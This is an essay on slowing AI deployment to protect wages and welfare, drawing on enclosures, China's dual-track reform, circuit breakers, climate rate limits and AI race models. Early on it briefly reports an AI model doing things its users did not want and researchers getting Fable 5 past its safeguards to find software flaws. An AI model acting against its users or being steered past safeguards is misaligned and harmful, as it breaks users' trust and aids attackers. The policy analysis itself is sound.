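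### What these gates leave out

The gates for AI models test for misuse and malfunction. Mythos could help criminals break into banks, and OpenAI's long-running model did things its users didn't want. OpenAI has brought in four outside organizations to assess its models, and *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists their subjects as alignment, safeguards and monitoring. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documentation before a company continues the most advanced reinforcement learning. Its guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating rules and investigations of misaligned behavior.

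A model could pass all these tests and still make output, engagement or clicks a bad guide to how well people live. It might do exactly what each customer asked, and as a result lower wages, hold people's attention longer than they would like, or fill public debate with so much text that readers stop trusting any of it.

Proposals for stricter laws leave out the same effects. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants mandatory outside tests for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Governments could block a model only over these dangers. For job losses, he proposes better statistics, wage insurance, tax incentives to keep staff and, if necessary, long-term income support.

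This division makes sense because a laboratory test can show whether a model helps someone make a weapon, but not what will happen to bookkeepers' pay. Companies would also try to use a power to block products for economic reasons against their rivals, and Amodei wants protection against political favoritism. But under his plan, nobody would have the authority to stop the next expansion if the statistics showed that output had stopped tracking household welfare.

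The Collingridge dilemma is that people often can't foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. Staged deployment is supposed to solve this by finding a scale large enough to reveal the effects but small enough to reverse. For economy-wide effects, there may be no such scale unless someone deliberately holds the economy there.

Suppose AI would cut pay in some occupation by 5% if every employer used it, and by proportionally less if fewer did. If the wage survey can't detect a fall of less than 1%, it will show nothing until 20% of employers have adopted AI. If wages also take two years to respond and adoption doubles every year, 80% of employers will be using AI by the time the survey shows the fall. If the regulator instead holds adoption at 20% for those two years, the survey will show the same fall while most employers still aren't using AI.

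### What an economic gate could measure

A gate for economy-wide effects should test whether a proxy still moves with the goal, because the level of wages or output alone can mislead. Suppose that in the past, typical pay rose by 6% in regions where output per worker rose by 10%. If pay rises by only 1% with the same increase in output per worker in regions that use a lot of AI, both figures have gone up, but output has become a much worse guide to how workers are doing.

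For attention, the proxy is usually the time people spend with a product. One way to test it is to pay a random sample of users to stop for a month and see how they feel. Hunt Allcott and colleagues did this with Facebook in 2018, and found that the people who stopped became slightly happier but knew less about the news. The second result matters for public debate, where a gate could test whether people who follow the news more closely are still better informed. Repeating such experiments at each stage would show whether time spent was becoming a better or worse proxy, although self-reported happiness is a proxy too.

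An economic gate would have to limit the use of AI rather than one company's release of a model. If Anthropic withheld a model because bookkeepers' pay was falling, employers could buy one from OpenAI or download a Chinese one. The gate could cap the share of a region's bookkeeping that firms may hand to AI from any supplier. It would also need different limits in different regions, as in the French job-search experiment.

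The regulator should set the passing score in advance, as Utah did with Legion. She might allow the next expansion only if median household income in the test regions has risen at least half as much as output over two years, though half is an arbitrary figure.

### Can a release be undone?

Anthropic faced an unplanned test of withdrawal three days after it released Fable 5. Amazon researchers had found a way to get the model to identify software flaws despite its safeguards. On June 12 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and its less restricted version, Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company shut off both models for everyone that day because it couldn't check users' nationality. After Anthropic added a new safeguard, the government lifted the controls,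 and Fable 5 returned on July 1.

A company can therefore withdraw a model from hundreds of millions of people within hours, provided the model runs on computers it controls. The government and Anthropic had much more trouble with the evidence. Anthropic objected that older models could find the same flaws, and that this standard would stop nearly all new releases. It has an obvious interest in saying so, but nobody had agreed beforehand on what would justify a withdrawal. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) proposes a scale that would rate future cases by how much a bypass adds to an attacker's abilities, how many kinds of attack it helps with, and how easy it is to use and to find, but none of these criteria would detect harm to the economy.

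People were already using the model in their work three days after its release. Capacity, a trade publication, reports that developers found their automated workflows frozen. UC Today's *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos* describes businesses in Europe and Asia that had no access for 19 days, and quotes a company founder who advises firms to write a second model into their contracts. That is sensible advice for any one firm, but it would make withdrawal less useful for slowing economic change. If every firm can switch suppliers overnight, a regulator who withdraws one model barely changes how much work AI does.

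Withdrawing AI from a whole line of work would be far harder, and would get harder each year. In the first month, an employer could rehire the people it had laid off. After five years, many of them would have retired or learned other trades, the firm might have given up the old office, and its competitors might be charging less than the old way of working costs. The firm could still turn the software off, but doing so could put it out of business.

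One remedy is to let a deployment move to the next stage only if it can still be reversed. A hospital that uses AI to assign beds could have staff assign them without it for one shift a month and report how long patients waited. Keeping those staff trained would use up some of the savings. If the hospital can't get through the shift safely, it shouldn't hand more decisions to the system until it can.

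## Have societies slowed economic change before, and did it help?

In *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), Adam Smith argued that where industries had grown large behind high tariffs, compassion might require Britain to restore free trade "only by slow gradations". If Britain removed the tariffs all at once, he wrote, cheap imports might leave many thousands of people without work.

He added almost immediately that the disorder would probably be much smaller than people imagined, because the largest industries already exported much of what they made and could survive foreign competition, and because most people who lost one job could find another. When Britain discharged more than 100,000 soldiers and sailors at the end of a recent war, he found hardly any increase in vagrancy, and a fall in wages only among merchant seamen. He worried more about factory owners, who could not sell their buildings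 and equipment without a large loss. For their sake, he thought such changes should come slowly and "after a very long warning".

Smith's optimism about workers depended on how easily they could move, and he wanted Britain to repeal the laws that kept poor people out of many trades and parishes. Modern evidence is less encouraging. Lehr and Restrepo found that few of the workers displaced by Chinese imports, or by Colombia's trade reform, moved to other work in any one year. A column from AIER, a free-market research institute, argues that trade should not be slowed because nobody seriously asks for new technology to arrive gradually. People now do ask for that, and treating the two alike could also mean slowing both, since a bookkeeper who loses her job to software is no better off than one who loses it to imports.

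In *The Great Transformation*, Karl Polanyi (1944) argued that a law can fail to stop a change and still help by slowing it. From the 1490s to the 1640s, the English Crown tried to stop landlords from fencing off open fields and common land, often to raise sheep. The landlords got their own servants onto the juries that were supposed to punish them. Some escaped a penalty by plowing a single furrow across a field, so plowing was a very poor measure of whether land still fed and employed people. Nineteenth-century historians concluded that the laws had been useless. Polanyi disagreed because "the rate of change is often of no less importance than the direction". He thought the outcome depended on whether people lost their land faster than they could find other ways to live.

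He claimed that England escaped grave damage only because the Crown had slowed the enclosures. But he admitted that the laws never seemed to have seriously obstructed enclosure, and he didn't estimate how fast it would have gone without them. His argument is a good reason not to judge a rate limit by whether the change eventually happened, but it is weak evidence that this limit worked.

### Market reform after communism

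Communist governments that moved to markets in the 1980s and 1990s chose very different speeds. Under China's dual-track system, a firm still had to deliver a planned quantity at the planned price but could sell anything beyond that at market prices.

Suppose a steel mill has to deliver 100 tons a year to a tractor factory at 500 yuan a ton, while the market price is 900. If the government abolishes the plan, the factory has to pay 40,000 yuan more for the same steel. Under the dual track, it still pays 500 yuan a ton. If the mill can make another 20 tons for 700 yuan each, it makes a 4,000 yuan profit by selling them at the market price. And if another firm has a better use for the planned steel, the tractor factory can resell it and keep the 400 yuan a ton difference. The steel then goes to the same users as in a free market, but nobody is worse off than under the plan.

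Lau, Qian and Roland argue in *Pareto-Improving Economic Reforms through Dual-Track Liberalization* that dual-track reform can be fully efficient without creating losers, provided that the original plan is feasible and the state keeps enforcing it. They conclude from China's experience that the strategy works.

The dual track set no limit on how fast the market sector could grow. It protected people by keeping old obligations in place while the market sector expanded, until the plan covered only a small part of China's output. It also let officials see a good's market price before they gave up the planned one.

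Enforcement was the difficult part, because the mill in the example could gain 400 yuan on every ton it diverted from the tractor factory to the market. *Dual track reforms* (Che and Facchini, 2007) shows that when the government's control is incomplete, firms can exploit the gap between the two tracks, and the reform may then waste resources or leave some people worse off. In China, well-connected people bought goods at planned prices and resold them at market prices, and anger at this corruption contributed to the protests of 1989. The Soviet Union also gave firms more freedom in the late 1980s, but its government was losing the power to make them deliver. Suppliers sent goods elsewhere, and shortages got worse. By the time Russia freed most prices in January 1992, it no longer had a working plan to keep as a second track.

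The table compares five countries, with rounded figures.

| Country | How it freed prices | Workers in farming at the start | Output afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Gradually, from 1978 | 70% | Grew by 9–10% a year in the 1980s |
| Vietnam | Mostly at once, in 1989 | 70% | Grew by 7–8% a year in the 1990s |
| Poland | Mostly at once, in 1990 | 25% | Fell for two years, then passed its 1989 level by 1996 |
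| Russia | Mostly at once, in 1992 | 15% | Fell by about 40% by 1998 |
| Ukraine | More slowly than Russia | 20% | Fell by about 60% by 1999 |

Speed doesn't explain the results, because Poland reformed quickly and did well, while Ukraine reformed more slowly than Russia and did no better. The economists Jeffrey Sachs and Wing Thye Woo argued in the 1990s that starting conditions mattered more. Most Chinese workers were on farms where they produced little, so new factories could hire them without closing anything. Nearly all Russians worked for the state, so new firms could grow only by drawing workers from old ones. Vietnam is the most useful comparison because it had as large a share of its workers on farms as China, reformed quickly and still grew.

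Starting conditions probably explain most of the gap between China and Russia, and the breakup of the Soviet Union, which cut factories off from their suppliers, explains some of the rest. So the comparison doesn't show that slower reform would have saved Russia. China's delay did help some people, though. Its state firms laid off more than 20 million workers from the late 1990s, but by then a large private sector could employ many of them, so the delay met Polanyi's standard of allowing time for adjustment.

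A rich country in which AI takes over office work would start out more like Russia than China. It has no large reserve of farmers for new industries to hire, and most of the change would come at the expense of jobs that people already have and value. Protecting those people would therefore be more important, but also more expensive.

China tried to speed up once, in August 1988, when its leaders announced a plan to free most of the remaining controlled prices over about five years. People expected prices to rise, so they withdrew their savings and bought whatever was in the shops, and the government shelved the plan within weeks. Although the schedule was fairly gradual, the announcement alone was enough to cause a rush.

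### Halting a falling stock market

A circuit breaker is a rate limit on prices. When a stock index moves too far in one day, the exchange pauses trading to give people time to work out whether the new prices make sense.

China introduced a stock market circuit breaker on January 1, 2016, after a crash the previous summer. Jian, Zhu and colleagues describe its rules in *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*. If the CSI 300 index of large companies moved 5% from the previous day's close, trading stopped for 15 minutes, and if it moved 7%, trading stopped for the rest of the day. On January 4, the first trading day, the index fell 5% by 1:12 p.m., and within about six minutes of trading resuming it was down 7%. On January 7 it was down 5% at 9:42 a.m. and 7% at 9:58, about a minute after trading resumed, so people could trade for less than 15 minutes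 that day. The regulator suspended the breaker from January 8, after four trading days.

Economists call one possible explanation the magnet effect. Suppose an investor needs cash by tonight, and the index is down 6%. If the market closes before she sells, she will have to borrow overnight, so she sells now even if she thinks the price is too low. Her sale pushes the index closer to 7%, which gives the next investor a stronger reason to sell.

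Jian and colleagues looked for this effect in minute-by-minute prices of futures on the index. They found 10 sudden jumps in the 624 minutes they studied under the breaker, compared with about three expected at the rate of the previous ten trading days. Jumps also became more likely as the index approached the 5% limit. When the index made a similarly large move in a period without the breaker, its distance from 5% had no such effect. But ordinary volatility did not rise near the limit, and neither did the chance that the next price change would be a fall. They left out trading after the first halt each day, so their results don't cover the final falls from 5% to 7%.

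Four trading days are very little evidence, and investors had another reason to sell. BOFIT, the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies, notes in *Chinese stock markets nosedive* (2016) that a six-month ban on sales by major shareholders was about to expire. Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016) quotes the regulator's spokesman as saying that the breaker was not the main reason for the slump, but that it had done more harm than good. That is probably fair. Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, also found a magnet effect, but of a different kind. In their mathematical model, volatility and trading rise sharply as a halt approaches, whereas volatility stayed stable near the limit in the Chinese futures prices. Their own data supported the model's predictions.

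The limits were also badly chosen. According to BOFIT, the same rule would have stopped trading 20 times in the previous summer alone, so a 5% move was not unusual for Chinese investors. The second limit was only two percentage points beyond the first, which gave anyone who still wanted to sell after the pause a strong reason to do so immediately.

American exchanges stop trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 index falls 7%, again if the fall reaches 13%, and for the rest of the day at 20%. In March 2020, as the coronavirus spread, they halted trading on four days, the 9th, 12th, 16th and 18th, according to records of the SEC, the American market regulator. The fall never reached 13%, although the index closed 12% down on March 16. Research by WFE, the stock exchanges' trade association, found that selling pressure eased after the halts and that traders tended to hold back just before them,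 the opposite of a "magnet effect", in which traders rush to sell before a halt.

An association of exchanges has an interest in that result. Also, three of the four halts came within about six minutes of the opening, which left little time for a rush. Hui Chen, one of the economists behind the model, asked in an MIT Sloan article whether so many pauses were needed when the market was responding to a major real shock. The halts didn't stop the fall, and on three of the four days the index closed lower than it had been when trading stopped. But a pause that gives people time to think can be useful even if they decide that the lower price is right.

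The American rules had needed several corrections. The first version, introduced in 1988, stopped trading for an hour when the Dow Jones index fell 250 points and for two hours when it fell 400, according to the SEC. A fall of 250 points was then about 12%. By October 1997 the first limit had been raised to 350 points, but the market had risen so much that this was a fall of only 4.5%. The exchanges halted trading for the first time that month, and when they reopened, prices dropped quickly to the second limit and trading ended for the day. Almost the same thing happened in China 18 years later. The American exchanges then switched to percentages and set the limits much further apart. IEX's *Price discovery during market wide circuit breakers* (2020) reports that they later decided these limits were too wide and narrowed them. They now have to review the system, including the limits, whenever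 the market falls 5%.

### A speed limit for global warming

The closest precedent for a limit based on a validated range comes from climate policy. The German government's scientific advisory council on global change (WBGU) tried to work out how much warming people and nature could tolerate, then calculated the carbon emissions this would allow. Its *Szenario zur Ableitung globaler CO2-Reduktionsziele und Umsetzungsstrategien* (1995) includes both a distance limit and a rate limit.

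To set the distance limit, the council started with the range of global average temperatures in the period that shaped today's environment, from 10.4°C in the last ice age to 16.1°C in the warm period before it. It extended this range by half a degree at each end, to 9.9°C and 16.6°C. The average in 1995 was 15.3°C, which was 1.3 degrees below the upper limit.

The council based its rate limit on estimated damage rather than past conditions. It assumed the world could just about bear costs of 5% of its total output, and judged that warming of 0.2°C per decade might cost that much once droughts, floods and storms were included. Ecologists thought ecosystems might struggle to adapt above 0.1°C per decade, and the council allowed double that. It called its assumptions about damage an educated guess.

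The two limits were connected. The council expected adaptation to get harder near the edge of the range, so in the last degree below the maximum it lowered the permitted rate to

0.2 × √(*T*<sub>max</sub> − *T*),

where *T* is the current temperature and *T*<sub>max</sub> is 16.6°C. A quarter of a degree from the edge, the limit is 0.1°C per decade, and at the edge it is zero. This is a sensible design for any limit based on a validated range. An economy deep inside the tested region can safely move fairly fast, because even a large error leaves it in familiar conditions, while one near the edge should move slowly enough to stop in time.

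The range guaranteed less than it seemed to. Nobody farmed or lived in cities during the earlier warm period, and the sea was probably at least six meters higher than today. The period shows that human beings and many of today's species can survive at 16.1°C, but it is little help in judging whether Shanghai or Bangladesh can. The council had validated its proxy, temperature, against survival, but most people also care about keeping their homes. The extra half degree made this worse by widening the range, when a safety margin should narrow it.

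The 2001 *Working Group III* report of the IPCC, the United Nations' climate science panel, restates the two limits as 2°C above the pre-industrial level and 0.2°C per decade, without judging whether they are realistic. According to *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (2026), human activity had warmed the planet by 1.37°C by 2025 and was adding 0.27°C per decade, with a likely range of 0.2 to 0.4°C. That leaves 0.63°C before the 2°C limit. At that distance, the council's formula permits only about 0.16°C of warming per decade, so the world is warming about 1.7 times as fast as the formula allows.

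Other recent estimates are higher. *Climate change warming accelerates to 0.35°C per decade, scientists confirm* (Martin, 2026) reports a study that filtered out natural swings such as El Niño and found warming of about 0.35°C per decade over the past ten years. *Seven of 16 planetary vital signs are at record extremes, scientists report* (Desdemona Despair, 2026) reproduces another estimate, which puts the rate since 2010 at 0.36°C. The methods differ, but all these estimates exceed the council's basic limit of 0.2°C.

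Exceeding the limit doesn't prove that the limit was right. The council's cost formula implies that warming at the present rate, this close to the edge, should cost about 14% of world output a year. Most economists' estimates of current damage are far lower. Either the council's guess was too pessimistic, or output is a poor proxy because it misses much of the damage.

### Why the climate limit did not bind

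The council's numbers were advice to one government, and no treaty made the rate limit binding. But the European Union adopted the 2°C limit in 1996, and the Paris Agreement of 2015 committed countries to stay well below it. The agreement does not limit warming per decade.

A rate of warming is hard to turn into instructions because nobody controls it directly. It depends on emissions from billions of people and on how the oceans and atmosphere respond over decades. It can also rise for good reasons. Tiny particles from burning coal and oil cool the planet but make people ill, so cleaner air has contributed to the recent high rate. In 1995 the council foresaw this conflict between cleaning the air and slowing the warming.

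It also projected the effects of delay. In one scenario, emissions kept growing for almost 30 years and then had to fall by about 40% within a few years to stay inside the window. In the other, emissions began to fall after about five years, by just under 1% a year. The late start allowed only 2% more emissions in total over two centuries, so the world would have given up very little by starting early. But each government would have had to pay its share at once for a benefit that went mostly to other countries and later generations. Greenhouse gas emissions instead averaged a record 54.6 billion tons of carbon dioxide equivalent a year from 2015 to 2024.

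The council may also have overestimated how far warming was below its limit. It put the rate in 1995 at about 0.07°C per decade, roughly a third of the limit. If the 0.35°C per decade that Martin reports is nearly double the rate from 1970 to 2015, the trend in those years was already just below 0.2°C. A rate limit requires an accurate measurement of the rate, which may take decades to get for a noisy quantity.

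### What separated the limits that worked

The limits that worked best applied to something an authority could control directly. An American exchange runs the computers that match buyers with sellers, so it can halt trading directly. When China's dual track worked, the state could tell each firm exactly what to deliver. By contrast, the Tudor kings relied on juries full of the landlords' servants, and the climate council had no way to make anyone emit less. Like the council, whoever set a limit on AI's effects on wages would have no direct way to enforce it. A limit on how much bookkeeping a firm may hand to software would be closer to the dual track, because an inspector can check a firm's records.

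China's stock market also shows the danger of a shared limit that stops everyone at once, because each investor wanted to sell before the others used up what was left. Under the dual track, each mill had its own quota and gained nothing by hurrying. Suppose a city lets companies replace 1,000 of its 10,000 call-center workers with AI this year. If permits go to whoever applies first, companies will rush to apply, including those whose systems aren't ready. If each company may instead replace a tenth of the call-center staff it had on some earlier date, it has no reason to rush, and it can't get a larger allowance by hiring more people now.

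It also matters whether a government can undo the effects of a badly set limit. Chinese regulators could withdraw their circuit breaker after four days because the old trading system was still there. Policies on trial in Chinese provinces could be withdrawn for the same reason. But a country that limits AI for ten years can't recover the income it gave up, and one that sets the limit too high may not be able to bring back the lost jobs. Both risks are reasons to begin with limits that expire unless renewed.

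None of these authorities checked whether prices or output still tracked how well people were living. Their limits usefully gave people time to adjust or think, but dealing with extremal Goodhart also requires someone to use that time to revalidate the measures. The American exchanges came closest, because they kept checking whether their limit still worked. They learned to do this after a limit shrank from about 12% to less than 5% over nine years while its wording hardly changed. A cap on AI written as a number of users or an amount of computing could become outdated in the same way, probably much faster.

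## What does slowing down cost, and what happens when rivals do not slow?

Slowing AI-driven change would delay its benefits, whether one country slowed or all did. A country that slowed alone would also fall behind countries that did not slow. An agreement between countries could remove this second loss but not the delay, so it helps to estimate the two separately.

### How much growth is at stake

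The best recent evidence comes from a survey in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago working paper. The survey, run between October 2025 and February 2026, asked economists, AI professionals, members of the public and people with a record of accurate forecasting how fast the American economy would grow. The median economist expected 2.5% a year in the late 2040s, close to the recent rate. When asked to assume that AI would surpass people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030, the median economist expected 3.5% for the same period, and the median AI professional expected 5.3%.

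The economists gave this scenario a 14% chance on average. AI has advanced quickly since then, so that estimate may be too low. But the experts disagreed mainly about what very capable AI would do to the economy, so faster technical progress doesn't settle the question.

Some published estimates lie far outside this range. Karger and colleagues cite Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to add about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth in the near term. They also cite Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who see roughly even odds of "explosive growth" by 2100 if AI can broadly replace human labor, and a model by Anton Korinek in which productivity could grow by more than 18% a year.

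Suppose a limit postpones faster growth by one year, during which the economy grows at 2.5%. If the faster rate is 3.5%, output will be about 1% lower in every later year than without the limit. If the faster rate is 5.3%, the loss is 2.7%, and if it is 18%, the loss is 13%.

These losses are measured in output, much of which might not reach most people. In the rapid-progress scenario, the economists expected the share of adults in the labor force to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050, with AI causing about half the fall, or roughly 10 million lost jobs. They expected the richest tenth of households to hold 80% of all wealth. In Korinek's model, wages collapse unless governments redistribute income. A worker in that economy would lose very little from a year's delay, and might even gain, although the delay would cost 13% of output.

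### If adoption is slow anyway

Some people think limits are unnecessary because firms adopt new technology slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor's examples of self-driving cars and electric factories support this view, as does research by Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn, who found that even powerful technologies can take decades to change an economy.

The RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), drafted mainly by language models, cites a large survey of AI researchers. The median respondent expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2047, but didn't expect full automation of labor until 2116. Sarma and colleagues take the later date to include the time needed for deployment. However, both questions were about what would be feasible, not what firms would adopt. Much of the gap therefore probably comes from the wording,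 so it is weak evidence of slow adoption.

If adoption is slow, limits on its pace will cost firms little. Suppose firms would replace 1% of their staff with software each year without a limit. A 5% cap would add only some paperwork, and it would restrict them only if the forecast proved wrong and they wanted to replace more than 5%.

Particular jobs can also change fast even when the average change is slow. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that after generative AI became common, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the American occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13% relative to other workers. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found a similar fall in Denmark, but it had little connection to whether firms had adopted AI, so the cause is still in dispute.

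### People who die waiting

Delay does more harm if AI would cure diseases. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could prevent most deaths from disease and aging.

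He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. If medicine gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Let *x* be the probability that launching superintelligence kills everyone. Launching it raises life expectancy if

1,400(1 − *x*) > 40,

which is true whenever *x* is below about 97%. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

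Waiting may still be better than launching at once. Suppose a launch today has a 30% risk of failure, safety research cuts that risk by a fifth each year, and 2.5% of people die each year. Someone alive now has a 70% chance of benefiting from an immediate launch. If the launch comes a year later, she has a 97.5% chance of being alive and the launch has a 76% chance of success, so her chance of benefiting is 74%. That chance peaks at 79% with a five-year wait and then declines, because the added risk of dying outweighs the extra safety. If research cut the risk by only 2% a year, even a one-year wait would lower her chance. Bostrom similarly finds that the best delay is usually less than ten years, and that both very fast and very slow safety progress favor an early launch.

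His calculation covers only people alive now. Anyone who also cares about future generations counts extinction as a much greater loss and should accept a longer delay if it makes people safer.

Deaths are a much better measure of what people care about than output, so this argument holds up fairly well even if economic measures fail. But a lifespan of 1,400 years is far outside the validated range. Nobody knows whether people would still enjoy life after 800 years, or what a society of such people would be like. The 33% limit involves much less extrapolation, since many people already live 20 years longer than average.

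The argument also counts more against delaying research than against limiting how firms use AI. A cap on automated bookkeeping would not keep a cancer drug from patients, although it would reduce AI companies' income, which might slow their research. Bostrom often favors developing the capability quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment. He also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

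### How much risk is growth worth?

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023, published in a journal in 2024), the economist Charles Jones put growth and the risk of extinction into one calculation. In his main example, AI raises consumption by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. He chose these figures only for illustration.

American estimates put the value of a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times what the average person consumes in a year. A 1% chance of losing everything is therefore about as bad as losing 6% of consumption. Since AI adds 10% to consumption, it is worth running for another year. As people get richer, they value their lives more relative to further consumption, and they should stop running AI when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption.

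How soon they reach that point depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value to them. Economists describe this with a number called risk aversion.

| Risk aversion | Years of AI-driven growth | Consumption at the end | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times as high | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% higher | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% higher | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the cost is 12% of consumption, which exceeds the 10% gain, so people should stop at once in all three cases.

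Jones also considers a single gamble taken at the start. With a risk aversion of 2, growth of 10% a year instead of 2% is worth up to a 4.9% chance of extinction. Even infinite consumption is worth only a 7.1% chance, because additional goods soon add almost nothing to people's lives. But if AI also halves the death rate through better medicine, the acceptable risk with 10% growth rises to 29%. Most of the case for accepting a large risk therefore depends on AI reducing mortality.

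The model assumes that every measured gain in consumption is real. If only 80% of the gain is real, the best stopping point moves from 40 years to 25, with a risk aversion of 1. If less than 60% is real, AI adds less than 6% a year to what people actually enjoy, which isn't worth a 1% chance of extinction. A government that relied on the official figures would still stop only after 40 years. The choice of risk aversion has a similar weakness, since nobody has observed how people feel when their whole society consumes 55 times as much as Americans do now.

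### Could faster growth be safer?

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, dispute the assumption that going slower is safer. Some dangerous technologies already exist, and a world that stops developing will have to live with them indefinitely. Let *A* be the level of technology, *δ*(*A*) the yearly risk at that level, and *s* the speed at which technology advances. The cumulative risk along the way is

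∫ (*δ*(*A*)/*s*) d*A*,

so doubling the speed halves it. Suppose the world has to pass through a dangerous stage with a risk of 1% a year. If this takes 50 years, the chance of disaster is about 39%. If it takes 25 years, the chance is 22%. If technology stops advancing partway through, disaster is certain in the long run.

Growth can also make people more willing to pay for safety, since giving up some consumption matters less to a richer society. Risk may therefore rise at first and later fall, as some kinds of pollution have. In a newer version, *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and may well be high.

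They say the basic argument holds only if the world is already on course to become safer and the technologies that reduce risk speed up along with those that create it. If safety depends on laws or research that take a fixed number of years, faster development only brings the dangers forward. Part of the time revalidation takes is also fixed, because some effects take years to appear.

Whether slowing down reduces risk also depends on the source of the risk. If each new invention carries its own danger, making the same inventions in half the time leaves the total danger unchanged. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan 2026) models an AI company that faces risk from both existing systems and each new advance. In the model, slowing down lengthens the company's exposure to existing systems and doesn't make the next advance safer unless the company uses the time for safety research.

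In Gan's main scenario, a company that develops AI at full speed has a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe. If it first puts all its computing power into safety research and then makes up the delayed development, the chance falls to 8%, even if that research is less productive than his central estimate. Customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services, including everything they would have received in the first two years. If the research is as productive as the central estimate, a pause of seven and a half months is enough to meet the scenario's limits on risk and delay, and customers lose about 4%. Gan took many of the inputs from a forecasting group's judgments, and nobody has measured how much a month of research improves safety.

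Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument about wealth also depends on the gains being real and reaching the people who want safety. If output doubled while most households' incomes fell, voters would have less to spend on safety, and perhaps less influence over how the owners of AI spent their money. In the extreme case, which Kulveit and colleagues describe with Bostrom's phrase "Disneyland with no children", a civilization keeps growing after nobody conscious is left to enjoy it, and faster growth would bring that outcome sooner.

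A participant in the forum discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* raised a different objection to an early draft, arguing that fear of being conquered can lead countries to spend money on dangerous technology no matter how rich they are.

### Falling behind alone

Suppose two countries start with economies of the same size. One limits AI and grows by 3% a year, while the other grows by 6%. After ten years, the faster country's economy is a third larger. If the faster country grows by 20% a year instead, its economy is 4.6 times as large. If the two rates are 2.5% and 3.5%, the median economist's figures, the gap is only 10%.

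In *What failure looks like*, Christiano expects states that slow down to fall behind. Because growth compounds, this could defeat even a limit that most governments kept. If countries with 90% of the world's output held growth to 3% a year while the rest grew by 20%, the fast growers would produce more than half of the world's output after fifteen years.

A larger economy also gives a country power whether or not its people live better. Output that no longer tracks welfare can still pay for missiles, chips and foreign allies. A government worried about its neighbors therefore has a reason to pursue growth even if growth has stopped helping households.

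The slower country has some advantages. It can import medicines and machines developed elsewhere, and it can watch what happens to the country that went first. Gans argued that people learn about many of AI's harms only by using it, which makes waiting less useful. But if a neighbor is already using AI in its hospitals, the country that waits can learn much of this from the neighbor's experience.

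A leading country may also be able to slow down for a while without losing its lead. Gan cites the forecasting group's estimate that the nearest rival would need about a year to catch up in advanced AI if the leader stopped. A year would allow a short pause in AI development, but not decades of slower economic change.

### Races and stag hunts

The best-known model of an AI race is Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice*. Each team chooses how much safety to give up for speed, and the first to finish gets the prize unless its AI causes a disaster. Suppose each team knows the other's capability and considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster. On a scale where 1 is complete safety, a leader who is 0.3 ahead in capability can maintain a safety level of only 0.3, because the other team would overtake a more careful leader. The chance of disaster is then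 70%. If teams consider losing only half as bad as a disaster, the leader can maintain a safety level of 0.6, and the chance falls to 40%.

People in experiments also take more risks when they are afraid of losing. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants could move one step per round safely or one and a half steps unsafely. Their taste for risk didn't fully explain their choices, which also depended on what their opponent did, how they had started and how much they feared falling behind. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) describes a similar pressure on governments. A new military AI system is most likely to cause errors and misunderstandings soon after its introduction, but countries afraid of their rivals may use it before that period is over.

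Whether restraint is possible depends on what each side would do if the other slowed down. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither raced. In a stag hunt, each side prefers to slow down if the other does, and races only if it expects the other to race. A promise to slow down is therefore unlikely to hold in a prisoner's dilemma unless somebody enforces it, but in a stag hunt it may hold if each side can see that the other is keeping it.

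At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if all his competitors paused too, and he answered, "I think so." Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. If both meant what they said, they were in a stag hunt, a game in which each player does best by cooperating, but only if the others cooperate too.

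In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) quote this exchange and work out when it applies. In their model, two firms develop a technology that may cause a disaster and permanently end both firms' profits. Suppose one more month of development would raise a firm's profits by 2%. If that month carries a 1% chance of disaster, the firm continues even if its rival has stopped. If the chance is 3%, the firm prefers to stop, provided its rival stops too. Both firms stop in time if each can see immediately that the other has stopped, but if they find out too slowly, both may keep developing the technology until disaster strikes.

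*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents a related model in which firms can pause and start again. The danger depends on how far the most advanced AI is ahead of safety research. Firms race when the danger is low and hold back when it is high. In between, either outcome can last, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. Restraint is harder when firms can hide new systems until release, because a firm can then build a lead before its rival reacts.

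### When the harm stays at home

In these models, racing endangers everyone, so a firm that stops alone is still exposed to a disaster caused by its rival. But if a country keeps pursuing output after output has stopped being a good measure of welfare, most of the harm falls on its own people. Slowing down then protects that country even if no others do the same.

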